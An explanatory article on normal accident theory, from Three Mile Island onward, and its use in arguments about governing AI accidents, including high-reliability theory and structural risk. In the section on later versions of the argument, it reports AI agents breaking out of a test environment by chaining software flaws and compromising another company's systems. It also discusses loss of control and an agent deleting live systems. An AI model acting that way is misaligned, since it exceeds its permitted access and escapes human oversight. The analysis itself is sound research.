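# Governance proposals based on the claim that AI accidents are normal

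## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory, which comes from the sociology of organisations, explains why some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), which grew out of a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the theory to argue that AI will have accidents of the same kind, and have based policy proposals on it.

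### Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the core of the plant's second reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure in the cooling circuit began to rise. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but it stuck open when it should have closed after the pressure fell, and cooling water poured out through it as steam.

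The operators did not know that the valve was still open, because the indicator light showed only that it had been sent a signal to close. The leak ran for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. No instrument measured the water level around the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators inferred the level from the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the circuit under pressure, but the leak was causing the pressurizer to fill while the core lost water.

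By then an emergency system had automatically started pumping in cooling water at high pressure. The operators' training had taught them to fear a pressurizer completely full of water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the staff had no way to silence the trivial ones. Over half the core melted. The containment held, and the NRC says the radioactive release was too small to have had any detectable effect on health.

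Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) counts four failures in the Three Mile Island accident, three of which had happened before, and argues that the staff would have easily handled any one of them on its own. The best evidence for a simpler explanation is the President's Commission's finding that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators on the same ground. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow replied that this verdict relies on knowledge that nobody in the control room had. The available readings showed no problem with the water over the core, some of the builder's own experts shared the operators' fear of overfilling, and the operators had to decide about the pumps before they could learn what kind of leak they were facing. Babcock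 & Wilcox then told plants to keep the pumps on. Within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and they were revised to be closer to the old ones.

That reply is stronger for the operators, who were baffled by the accident, than for the organisations around them, which already had a fair description of it in their files. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the pumps. That reactor was running at 9 per cent power and was not harmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in writing that the same event at full power could well uncover the core, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the problem more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Neither warning reached the companies running the plants. Perrow answers that such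 warnings stand out only afterwards, since the NRC was receiving some 2,000 event reports a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, add that years of informal workarounds for small anomalies had become standard practice at Three Mile Island.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow traced the outcome to two properties of the plant as a whole. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or understand at the time. The everyday example in *Normal Accidents* is a missed appointment. A cracked coffee pot delays someone, and in the rush they lock their keys indoors. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each problem is trivial and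 most have a backup, but the person misses the appointment because the problems interact in a way nobody planned.

The same book describes a shipping accident with the same structure and worse results. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans, grazed a submerged wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, flowed along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realising that oil was burning, sprayed the fire with water, which spread it. The tank and the engine room were close to each other but had no functional connection.

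Closeness is one of several features that Perrow lists as sources of complexity. Others are feedback loops, instruments that give only indirect information, and shared connections that allow a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate parts at once. Engineers usually guard against failure by adding backups, but in Perrow's theory each backup is also one more part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from 1966, when a piece of zirconium fitted inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

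Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that a failure in one quickly affects the next. A traveller with five minutes between two trains has a tightly coupled journey, because a short delay to the first train means missing the second. With an hour between them, the same delay doesn't matter. Reactors can have very little slack. Perrow notes that the steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 minutes in other makers' designs. The company built them that way so that the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved expensive downtime.

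Besides having time constraints, a tightly coupled system requires steps in a fixed order, allows only one method of reaching the goal, and has only the spare parts and substitutes that were designed into it. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise and often find a workable substitute that no one planned.

### The two-by-two chart

Crossing the two properties gives a chart with four cells. Perrow calls the opposite of complex interactions "linear", meaning that failures follow a sequence people can see and understand. These are some of the placements in *Accidents, Normal*:

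| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Railways, dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research and development firms |

A railway has little slack, but when something fails, staff mostly recognise the consequences. A dam is a more extreme case, because engineers can understand exactly what is going wrong and still be unable to stop it. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact in unexpected ways with a fault near the end. A university has many unplanned interactions and values them, but it can replace an absent lecturer and reverse a mistaken decision later. Nuclear plants combine surprising interactions with no time to work them out, and Perrow expects normal accidents in systems of this kind.

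Perrow's chart shows tendencies. Most interactions are linear in every system, even a nuclear plant, and a complex system has more complex interactions than most. A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow's own example is air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart.

### What "normal" means

A normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, happens when several failures interact in ways nobody expected, and it follows from how the system is built. In a component failure accident, parts fail in a sequence that designers could foresee. The distinction doesn't depend on how much damage the accident does. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thinks they are preventable.

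Perrow's category of normal accidents is narrow and excludes several famous disasters. He left out the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl reactor and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he also excluded the Fukushima nuclear disaster, because the company that ran the plant had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Writers who borrow the theory often apply it more loosely. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023), for example, describes Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined.

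Even Three Mile Island fits the theory awkwardly. In the 2012 essay, a normal accident is one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but the 2001 article concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard. Perrow claims that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but a single plant's history cannot settle what would have happened under better management.

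Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. As he puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." These accidents are rare because several things must go wrong together in just the right way. But it is hard to plan for an inevitable accident without knowing its rate. If the expected wait is ten thousand years, a plant that runs for forty will probably never have one. In 1981 Perrow did predict about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors within five years, but that number matched the count of those that had already happened and was not derived from the chart. The President's Commission could draw on a conventional risk study from 1974, which implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected somewhere in the 400-odd reactor-years that American plants had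 accumulated by then.

An accident need not become a catastrophe. By Perrow's figures, the leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but these lacked other necessary conditions, such as an unfavorable wind or an unwarned population nearby. Perrow found this only partly reassuring. He suspected that risky systems keep getting built partly because it is hard to kill thousands of people at once.

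### The dilemma of control

A system's position on the chart affects who should be in charge. When interactions are complex, the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to investigate and improvise, because they are the ones who can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Tight coupling leaves no time for that. Responses must be fast and drilled, and only the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system, so authority belongs at the centre.

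A railway can therefore centralise, and a university can leave its departments alone, without much loss. A nuclear plant needs centralised and decentralised control at once, and Perrow judged it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to have both. The accident at Three Mile Island gives evidence for each need. Operators wrongly overrode the automatic pumps, which favours a fixed response that nobody on shift may alter. Yet by Perrow's account, the whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not looked at the problem afresh, and no fixed response would have supplied that person's insight.

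Perrow found that designers and managers tend to resolve the tension by centralising, partly because they like to hold power. He saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. High reliability theory, a rival school, holds that some organisations overcome this problem. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the theory's account of how they do so, in which the centre sets the goals and the safety culture, and the people on the spot make the decisions.

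### From reactors to AI

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are one of the two kinds of AI system that matter most for the governance proposals. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or draft a contract, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will connect it to.

An AI agent is an AI model given tools and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. It might search the web, run programs and change files. Each step depends on the result of the last, and often no person approves the steps in between.

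In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues placed AI on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling. They judged the models of that time to be complex but still loosely coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another, and they expected future models to become more tightly coupled, moving closer to nuclear plants on the chart. If they were right, AI is heading towards the kind of system that Perrow proposed to abandon, shrink or redesign. But he had in mind reactors and chemical works, which stay in one place and have an identifiable operator, whereas a frontier model can run in many places at once, inside products its developer has never seen. Governments must still decide what to do about such a technology if they cannot prevent all of its accidents.

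## The argument that AI accidents are inevitable, and its critics

A government that expects to prevent every serious AI accident will plan differently from one that expects some to happen anyway. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued for the second expectation. The argument takes a general premise from Perrow and adds four about AI:

1. Any system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw.
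2. AI systems are complex and opaque.
3. Many of them are also fast and tightly coupled.
4. The people who build and run them have goals besides safety.
5. Competition makes all of this worse.
6. Therefore large errors will happen, and engineers cannot design them out, at least without giving up many of the technology's benefits.

The evidence for opacity starts with ordinary software, which contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code by the estimates Maas cites. Machine learning systems are harder to understand because they pick up their behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. Nobody can read that behaviour off the code, and developers cannot test such a system in every situation it will meet. When it fails, they may be unable to tell whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker's input caused it. Operators may not know what a near miss would look like, so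 they may get few warnings before a serious failure.

Speed makes these errors harder to stop. Trading programs and automated cyber defences react to one another faster than the parts of a reactor do, and a human supervisor may notice an error too late. Engineers can add safeguards, such as a tripwire that shuts the system down when it does something forbidden. But these safeguards have the same drawback as Perrow's backups, and operators tend to trust them too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, faulty identification equipment led Patriot air defence batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft, and Maas cites evidence that crews approved wrong requests out of habit.

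Developers also want to ship products, so a team close to a deadline has a reason to ignore an anomaly that looks minor. A company may keep an incident secret because the details would reveal how its AI works. Competition adds to the pressure. In Maas's extreme case, a "flash war", rival military systems provoke each other before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs have set off sudden market crashes.

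These claims about goals and competition fit poorly with the rest of the argument. In Perrow's strict sense, a normal accident happens even when everyone tries hard to be safe, so complexity and coupling should be enough to produce it. Haste and secrecy make accidents more likely, but better management could have prevented an accident caused by a skipped test. Including such accidents makes Maas's prediction more likely to come true, but it also makes it harder to defend calling them "inevitable".

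Maas allows two exceptions. The first is decisions that people process slowly. Maas calls a court's use of a biased sentencing algorithm a real and pressing problem, but people have to act on each output, so they have time to notice errors. The second is fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation and even rivals have a reason to share lessons. Neither exception applies on a battlefield, where speed is an advantage and an opponent may be trying to make the system fail.

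The exception for slow decisions is weaker than it looks, because slack gives people time to catch an error but they may not use it. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that denied food rations to an applicant, who then starved, and a machine translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them" and led to an innocent man's arrest. Both look like component failures in Perrow's terms, and neither required a decision within seconds.

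### Later versions of the argument

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a procedure for scoring an AI system before it fails. An assessor rates the coupling around the AI as low, medium or high and its interactions as linear, moderate or complex, and a table converts the two ratings into a risk of a system accident. The assessor also records how much opportunity people have to intervene: the delay between an output and its effect, how well they can see the system's state, how often anyone checks it, and how easily they could correct a fault.

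One of their worked examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. They rated the accident risk from its movements as medium and put the maximum damage at $200, after imagining what a malicious person could do with control of the robot. Then a similar robot tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Although they had deliberately looked for the worst case on a simple household machine, they added a footnote conceding that this exceeded the harm they had thought possible.

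Bianchi and colleagues proposed that two more properties matter for AI besides complexity and coupling. The first, availability, means that almost anyone can obtain the technology. Few organisations can build a reactor or a dam, but anyone can download the code for many AI models and run it on common hardware, so the possible points of failure are spread around the world. The second, incompleteness, means that AI systems work only up to a certain level of performance. A power plant should produce electricity whenever conditions are normal, but researchers often accept a model as working once it passes a threshold score, and it will still get some ordinary cases wrong. Models can also do badly on real data that differs from their training data, an observation Bianchi and colleagues credit to Alan Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control* (2021), which also applies Perrow to AI.

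Incompleteness strengthens the case for normal accidents more than its proponents point out. A normal accident requires several failures to coincide. If one part of the system is a model that errs routinely, one of those failures is nearly always present, so fewer others have to coincide for an accident to happen.

They also explain why AI became harder to check. Early machine translation worked in separate steps, such as tagging parts of speech and then looking up words, so developers could check each step before its errors spread to the next. A modern neural network does the whole job at once, with no intermediate results of that kind to inspect.

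Their January 2023 judgement that AI was still loosely coupled is out of date for many uses. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, a commentary on their essay, dates the change to OpenAI's support for plug-ins, which let a chatbot call outside services. In June 2026, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* took as its representative case a coding agent at work inside a frontier AI company, and analysed it as a complex, tightly coupled system. The paper defines loss of control partly by time, in that people have lost control when they can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code and infrastructure soon enough to prevent serious harm. A month later, as Barkett and colleagues recount, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment by chaining software flaws together and compromised another company's live systems.

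Other uses have hardly changed. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can ignore the answer, even if the same model also runs an agent with access to a company's servers. Coupling depends on what people connect a model to, so the claim that "AI" in general is tightly coupled is too broad to be true or false.

### What "inevitable" means in numbers

Suppose that a serious accident has probability p in each trial, where a trial is one developer operating for one year. The chance that a trial passes without an accident is 1 − p. If trials are independent, the chance that n of them all pass safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one accident is:

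1 − (1 − p)^n

Ten developers operating for ten years make 100 trials. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows the chance of at least one accident among ten developers. Nobody has measured p for serious AI accidents, so all these figures are illustrations.

| Yearly chance per developer | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
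| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |

As long as p stays above some fixed positive minimum, the chance of an accident approaches 100% as the years go by. This is what "inevitable" means mathematically, and it is true of every row in the table. But a government planning for the next thirty years would treat a 95% chance very differently from a 3% chance. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a remark by Shrivastava and colleagues, who tried to reconcile the rival theories of accidents, that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when the expected wait is longer than the life of the system. Perrow's premise gives a reason to think that p is above zero, but not to choose one row of the table over another.

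The formula also treats p as constant, and p can fall. If each of the ten developers starts at 1% and halves its risk every year, the chance that any of them ever has a serious accident is only about 18%. An accident that is possible every year therefore need not be inevitable, if people reduce the risk fast enough. This is the strongest purely mathematical objection to the argument. Maas's other premises are the best answer to it, because developers who hurry and hide their errors are unlikely to halve their risk year after year.

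The risk can also rise. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and safety techniques may not carry over. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that methods that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. Counting trials by the year may also hide growth. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a model that works faster than a person but has the same error rate makes more errors in the same time. If n should count actions, a developer that doubles its agents' workload doubles n.

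The other assumption is that failures are independent, and AI developers may well violate it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. Ordinary software failed this way in 2024, when a badly formatted update to one widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

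Correlation between developers' accidents lowers the chance of at least one accident without changing the average number. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of an accident every year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 63%. If all ten developers share one flaw, so that in any year either all of them have an accident or none does, that chance falls to just under 10%. The average over the decade is one accident in both cases, because the rare bad year now brings ten at once. The chance of at least one accident is therefore a misleading measure of safety on its own. For a government that has to respond to the damage, ten simultaneous accidents could be much worse than ten separate ones.

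### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study organisations that ran dangerous operations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, with very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. If such organisations can keep p close to zero for decades, Perrow's first premise has little practical use.

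*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how these organisations work. They reward maintenance as well as novelty. Their staff treat small irregularities as information about the state of the system, and investigate failures to improve it rather than relying mainly on blaming individuals. Responsibilities overlap so that people check one another's work. For example, since the US Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to assure the quality of work on submarine hulls, only one submarine in the programme has been lost in an accident, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service faster.

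The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the main reply in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. No American weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so the military looked like a model of high reliability, but Sagan found repeated false alarms and near accidents. He argued that organisations have several goals at once and that their members protect their own interests and reputations, which distorts what gets reported and learned.

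Sagan also showed that backups could create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was watching the base as a backup, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed both the radar and its backup, and commanders might easily have mistaken that for an attack.

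Both sides can cite this history. The near accidents Sagan describes show that the danger was real, but a reliability researcher can answer that none of them led to a nuclear explosion, perhaps because the organisation was good at catching errors. A record without accidents cannot settle the matter either, because it is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten developers each had a 3% yearly chance of a serious accident, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them had one in ten years.

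Long quiet periods can even make trouble more likely. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how engineers in the 1970s and 1980s found that some adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machinery they control, would run steadily for a long time and then suddenly oscillate. The steady running had given the controllers too little varied input to keep their estimates accurate. Similarly, people can slip into what Shrivastava and colleagues call "practical drift", the gradual departure of local practice from written procedure. Staff find shortcuts, nothing goes wrong, and the system becomes looser than its designers intended. When an emergency then forces everyone to coordinate closely again, they are unprepared. Shrivastava and colleagues, as summarised by Williams and Yampolskiy, use this idea to reconcile high-reliability theory with normal accident theory. On their account, the first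 describes an organisation while its good practices last, and the second describes what can happen after they decay.

This is a sensible compromise, but it shifts the disagreement to how long an organisation can resist drift. Air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow, because part of its safety came from the looser coupling that he recommended. The submarine record is better evidence, since nobody can give a submerged vessel much slack.

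If the reliability researchers are right, governments should focus more on how AI developers run themselves and less on restricting what they build. A regulator could require drills, investigations of anomalies, and staff with the authority to stop a release. But AI developers lack some of the conditions under which the organisations known for high reliability succeeded. Williams and Yampolskiy write that these organisations commonly make safety a strategic priority and limit their use of trial and error. AI companies compete to release products and learn a great deal from mistakes made after release. Barkett and colleagues add that the frontier laboratories are mostly about a decade old or younger, so they have had little time to build such habits.

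The technology industry has one reliability tradition of its own, site reliability engineering, which large platforms use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service is allowed, and a team that uses it up is expected to delay new features. Kroll and colleagues offer this as proof that software companies can manage risk, though they note that leaders often keep the power to override the budget. They also think it works because companies have a long-term interest in avoiding downtime. They conclude that companies need regulation or other outside pressure to adopt safety measures that would cost them money and never pay off.

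### Vague categories and few cases

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow gave no clear criteria for measuring complexity and coupling, and that very few accidents fit the definition of a normal accident. Two years later Hopkins re-examined Three Mile Island and concluded that even this accident did not fit, because management failures, particularly in passing on warnings, were enough to explain it. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and two co-authors also questioned Perrow's categories. They objected that he treated backups as the engineer's main defence, when engineers can often remove a hazard from the design altogether.

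The literature on AI gives good evidence for Hopkins's complaint about vagueness. In 2018 Maas judged that emerging AI systems met all of Perrow's criteria. In 2023, when AI had spread much further, Bianchi and colleagues judged that it was not yet tightly coupled. AI had not become less tightly coupled in between. The two judgments differ because Maas was thinking of trading programs and weapons that react to one another at speed, while Bianchi and colleagues were asking how often developers feed one model's output into another.

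Williams and Yampolskiy give coupling a third meaning, a measure of how many connections the AI has with other components and how strong they are. Perrow was mainly concerned with how much slack there is, and a system with many connections can still have hours of slack in each. They also concede that the difference between simple and complex interactions is "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a novice may look straightforward to an experienced operator.

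Definitions of a system accident vary. In Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, it is an accident in which failures interact in a way the designers had not anticipated. For Williams and Yampolskiy, it is one in which the operators could not comprehend events. If a developer's safety team has predicted a failure but the customer who runs the model has never heard of it, the event would be a system accident only under the second definition.

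The best reply is that a concept can be useful without a precise scale. A university clearly has more slack than a nuclear plant, and a regulator often needs to know only which of two designs has more. Where more precision matters, the assessor can replace "coupling" with measurable quantities. Williams and Yampolskiy do part of this when they ask how many seconds or days pass before an output takes effect and how often a person checks. A rule about those quantities could work without Perrow's chart.

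The objection about the small number of cases is harder to answer. Perrow's defenders can say that the theory was only meant to explain the accidents that remain after managers have fixed everything they can. But then a government would gain more, at least at first, from preventing component failures, which are far more common. So even if the theory is true, the small number of cases makes it a weaker guide to priorities.

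Another objection from Leveson's work concerns Perrow's definition of normal accidents, which begin with failures of parts. As Kroll and colleagues explain, drawing on Leveson, accidents can also happen when no part has failed, because components that each meet their specification can combine in a harmful way. An AI model, for example, may do exactly what its developers tested it to do and still cause harm in a setting they never considered. Treating a large model as one component doesn't solve the problem, since that component still contains many functions and human decisions. Widening Perrow's definition to include such cases would extend the theory to accidents of a kind he did not describe.

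Leveson's alternative, called system safety, leads to different advice. Engineers define the harms they want to avoid, identify the conditions that could lead to them, and change the design or add controls to prevent those conditions. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons from this tradition for AI, and asks designers to assume that the system will fail and to show how they would prevent harm when it does. Dobbe starts from a position close to Perrow's but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If Leveson and Dobbe are right, regulators should require developers to show this before they deploy a system, and should restrict only those uses for which no developer can.

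### Hazards that people knew about

Kroll and colleagues review disasters in which people knew about the hazard beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on it. They reject the common belief that disasters are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. Engineers had repeatedly warned about launching the *Challenger* space shuttle in the cold. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and the department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

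AI has produced similar cases. In 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under the side of a truck in a fatal collision. A Tesla Model 3 repeated the sequence in 2019 (Macrae 2021). Even if no one could have foreseen the first crash, the second was foreseeable because the same sequence had already occurred.

One of the AI cases in Kroll and colleagues' own review supports the opposite conclusion. A US healthcare model was meant to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and it used past spending to measure how ill they were. Black patients spent far less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

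Perrow never meant most of the famous disasters that Kroll and colleagues name, including *Challenger*, to count as normal accidents. Their real disagreement is over Three Mile Island, where the best reply to Kroll and colleagues is Perrow's point that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Studies of disasters also leave out the warnings that no disaster followed. Barkett and colleagues, who draw similar lessons from three disasters, acknowledge that their cases show how such failures develop but not how often they happen.

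Hindsight is a weaker explanation in the case of Silicon Valley Bank, where the department responsible for risk gave a specific warning and then changed its model. Kroll and colleagues' objection holds for cases like this one, where an organisation received good information and chose to discount it.

They cite Perrow with approval, though, and one of their headings is "Failure is Normal", so their account is not a refutation of him. They mainly object to people who use complexity as an excuse. They argue that responsibility in AI development tends to disappear when an organisation regards failures as inevitable and unpredictable. A 2026 essay on AIhub makes a related complaint about the phrase "autonomous behaviour". If an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, the essay argues, the phrase hides the decisions of the people who chose its permissions, designed its training and deployed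 it. Perrow would have agreed that blame should move from the operators to the people who designed the system, but those designers could easily use the phrase "normal accident" to excuse themselves.

The two positions also differ less in their practical consequences than they first appear to. If Kroll and colleagues are right that organisations under commercial pressure regularly ignore hazards they know about, accidents will keep happening for social reasons, even if every one of them was technically preventable, and governments will still need to prepare for them. The positions do differ on the case for giving up the technology. On Perrow's view, better management cannot make the most dangerous systems safe, so restriction may be the only remedy. On the view of Kroll and colleagues, a government should first try to change how organisations respond to warnings.

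They therefore propose that companies give critics protected channels and real influence over decisions, and that outside rules protect people who raise concerns and penalise firms that ignore documented hazards. Permission to object is not enough, because an organisation can hear an objection and proceed anyway. They think the company has to agree beforehand that certain objections will stop a launch, so that nobody can reopen the question when a deadline is close.

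## Accident, misuse and structural risk

Writers on AI risk usually sort harms by cause, because the cause suggests a remedy. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write scam letters, a government can punish the criminal or make the tool harder to get. If a medical AI misreads a scan, its developer can train and test it better. A normal accident is hard to sort this way, because it can happen without a criminal or a careless developer.

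### Two classes with separate remedies

Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, and accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm nobody intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and lists five research problems for engineers. A system may have the wrong objective, so that it causes side effects or exploits a loophole in its reward. Its objective may be right but impractical to check often. It may do damage while it is still learning, or go wrong in conditions unlike its training.

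According to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach by 2019. People who worried about misuse looked to fields such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can heal or harm, and discussed reviewing AI research before publication. People who worried about accidents turned to machine learning engineers, who tried to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail badly in new circumstances.

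Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that people who classify a harm as misuse assume it could have been prevented by changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while people who classify it as an accident assume a more patient, competent or cautious engineer could have prevented it. Both groups assume that changing one agent's behaviour would make the harm much less likely.

### What the two classes leave out

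Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of accident and misuse focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

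Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective to the categories of accident and misuse. Structural risk is the risk that AI changes incentives or the wider environment, or is shaped by them, in ways that lead to harm without a single culprit or malfunction. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

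AI can also create risk by changing its environment. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI could find hidden submarines and missiles by analysing surveillance data, a government might fear losing its weapons and escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system, and better testing would not have prevented it, because nothing had malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They see the same mechanism in more ordinary harms, such as monopolies that form because AI favours large companies.

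The environment can also influence AI by changing how people build and use it. This direction of influence matters more for accidents.

### The Uber crash

In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigators found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators had first blamed self-driving cars' weak vision systems, which would have made better vision the remedy.

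So far the crash looks like an ordinary accident caused by poor engineering decisions, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped. But they also ask why the engineers took the risk. The team wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects, and more skilled engineers would have faced the same pressure.

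The remedies for this competitive pressure are legal and political. Legislatures, agencies and courts can set rules and liability that every company knows about and has to accept. If a regulator banned all road tests with the emergency brake off, for example, a team that left its brake on would no longer look worse than its rivals, because their cars would have to brake too. No company can get this effect by hiring better engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle is that regulators tend to lack resources and competence.

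The obstacle is greater between countries, because no authority can impose rules on all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Commanders in that position might knowingly deploy accident-prone weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose an international agreement, which would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on limits, technical means of monitoring compliance and credible punishment for violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as evidence that rival countries can sometimes reach such agreements.

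The Uber crash does not fully pass the paper's own test, though, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the automatic emergency braking on would probably have prevented this death. The pressure on the team explains why a crash of this kind was likely to happen sooner or later, at Uber or at another company in the same position.

### A class of risk or a way of looking at risk

The idea caught on quickly, and by December 2022 a legal paper, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), listed accident, misuse and structural risks as the standard types. People also began to discuss what share of the risk from AI was structural. Clarke (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, argued that this question makes little sense because structure is a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, so structural risks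 can also be accidents or misuse. Clarke thought it better to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures.

In one of Clarke's examples, developers publish a language model because they want the credit, and someone else uses it to spread misinformation. This is misuse with a structural cause. A government that recognizes that cause might ask whether journals and employers should reward the publication of such models, as well as pursuing the propagandist.

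Clarke later doubted that the abstraction was worth keeping. In a comment under the post, Clarke wrote that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture of all three, and that it is unclear what it means for a harm to be "mostly" due to one of them.

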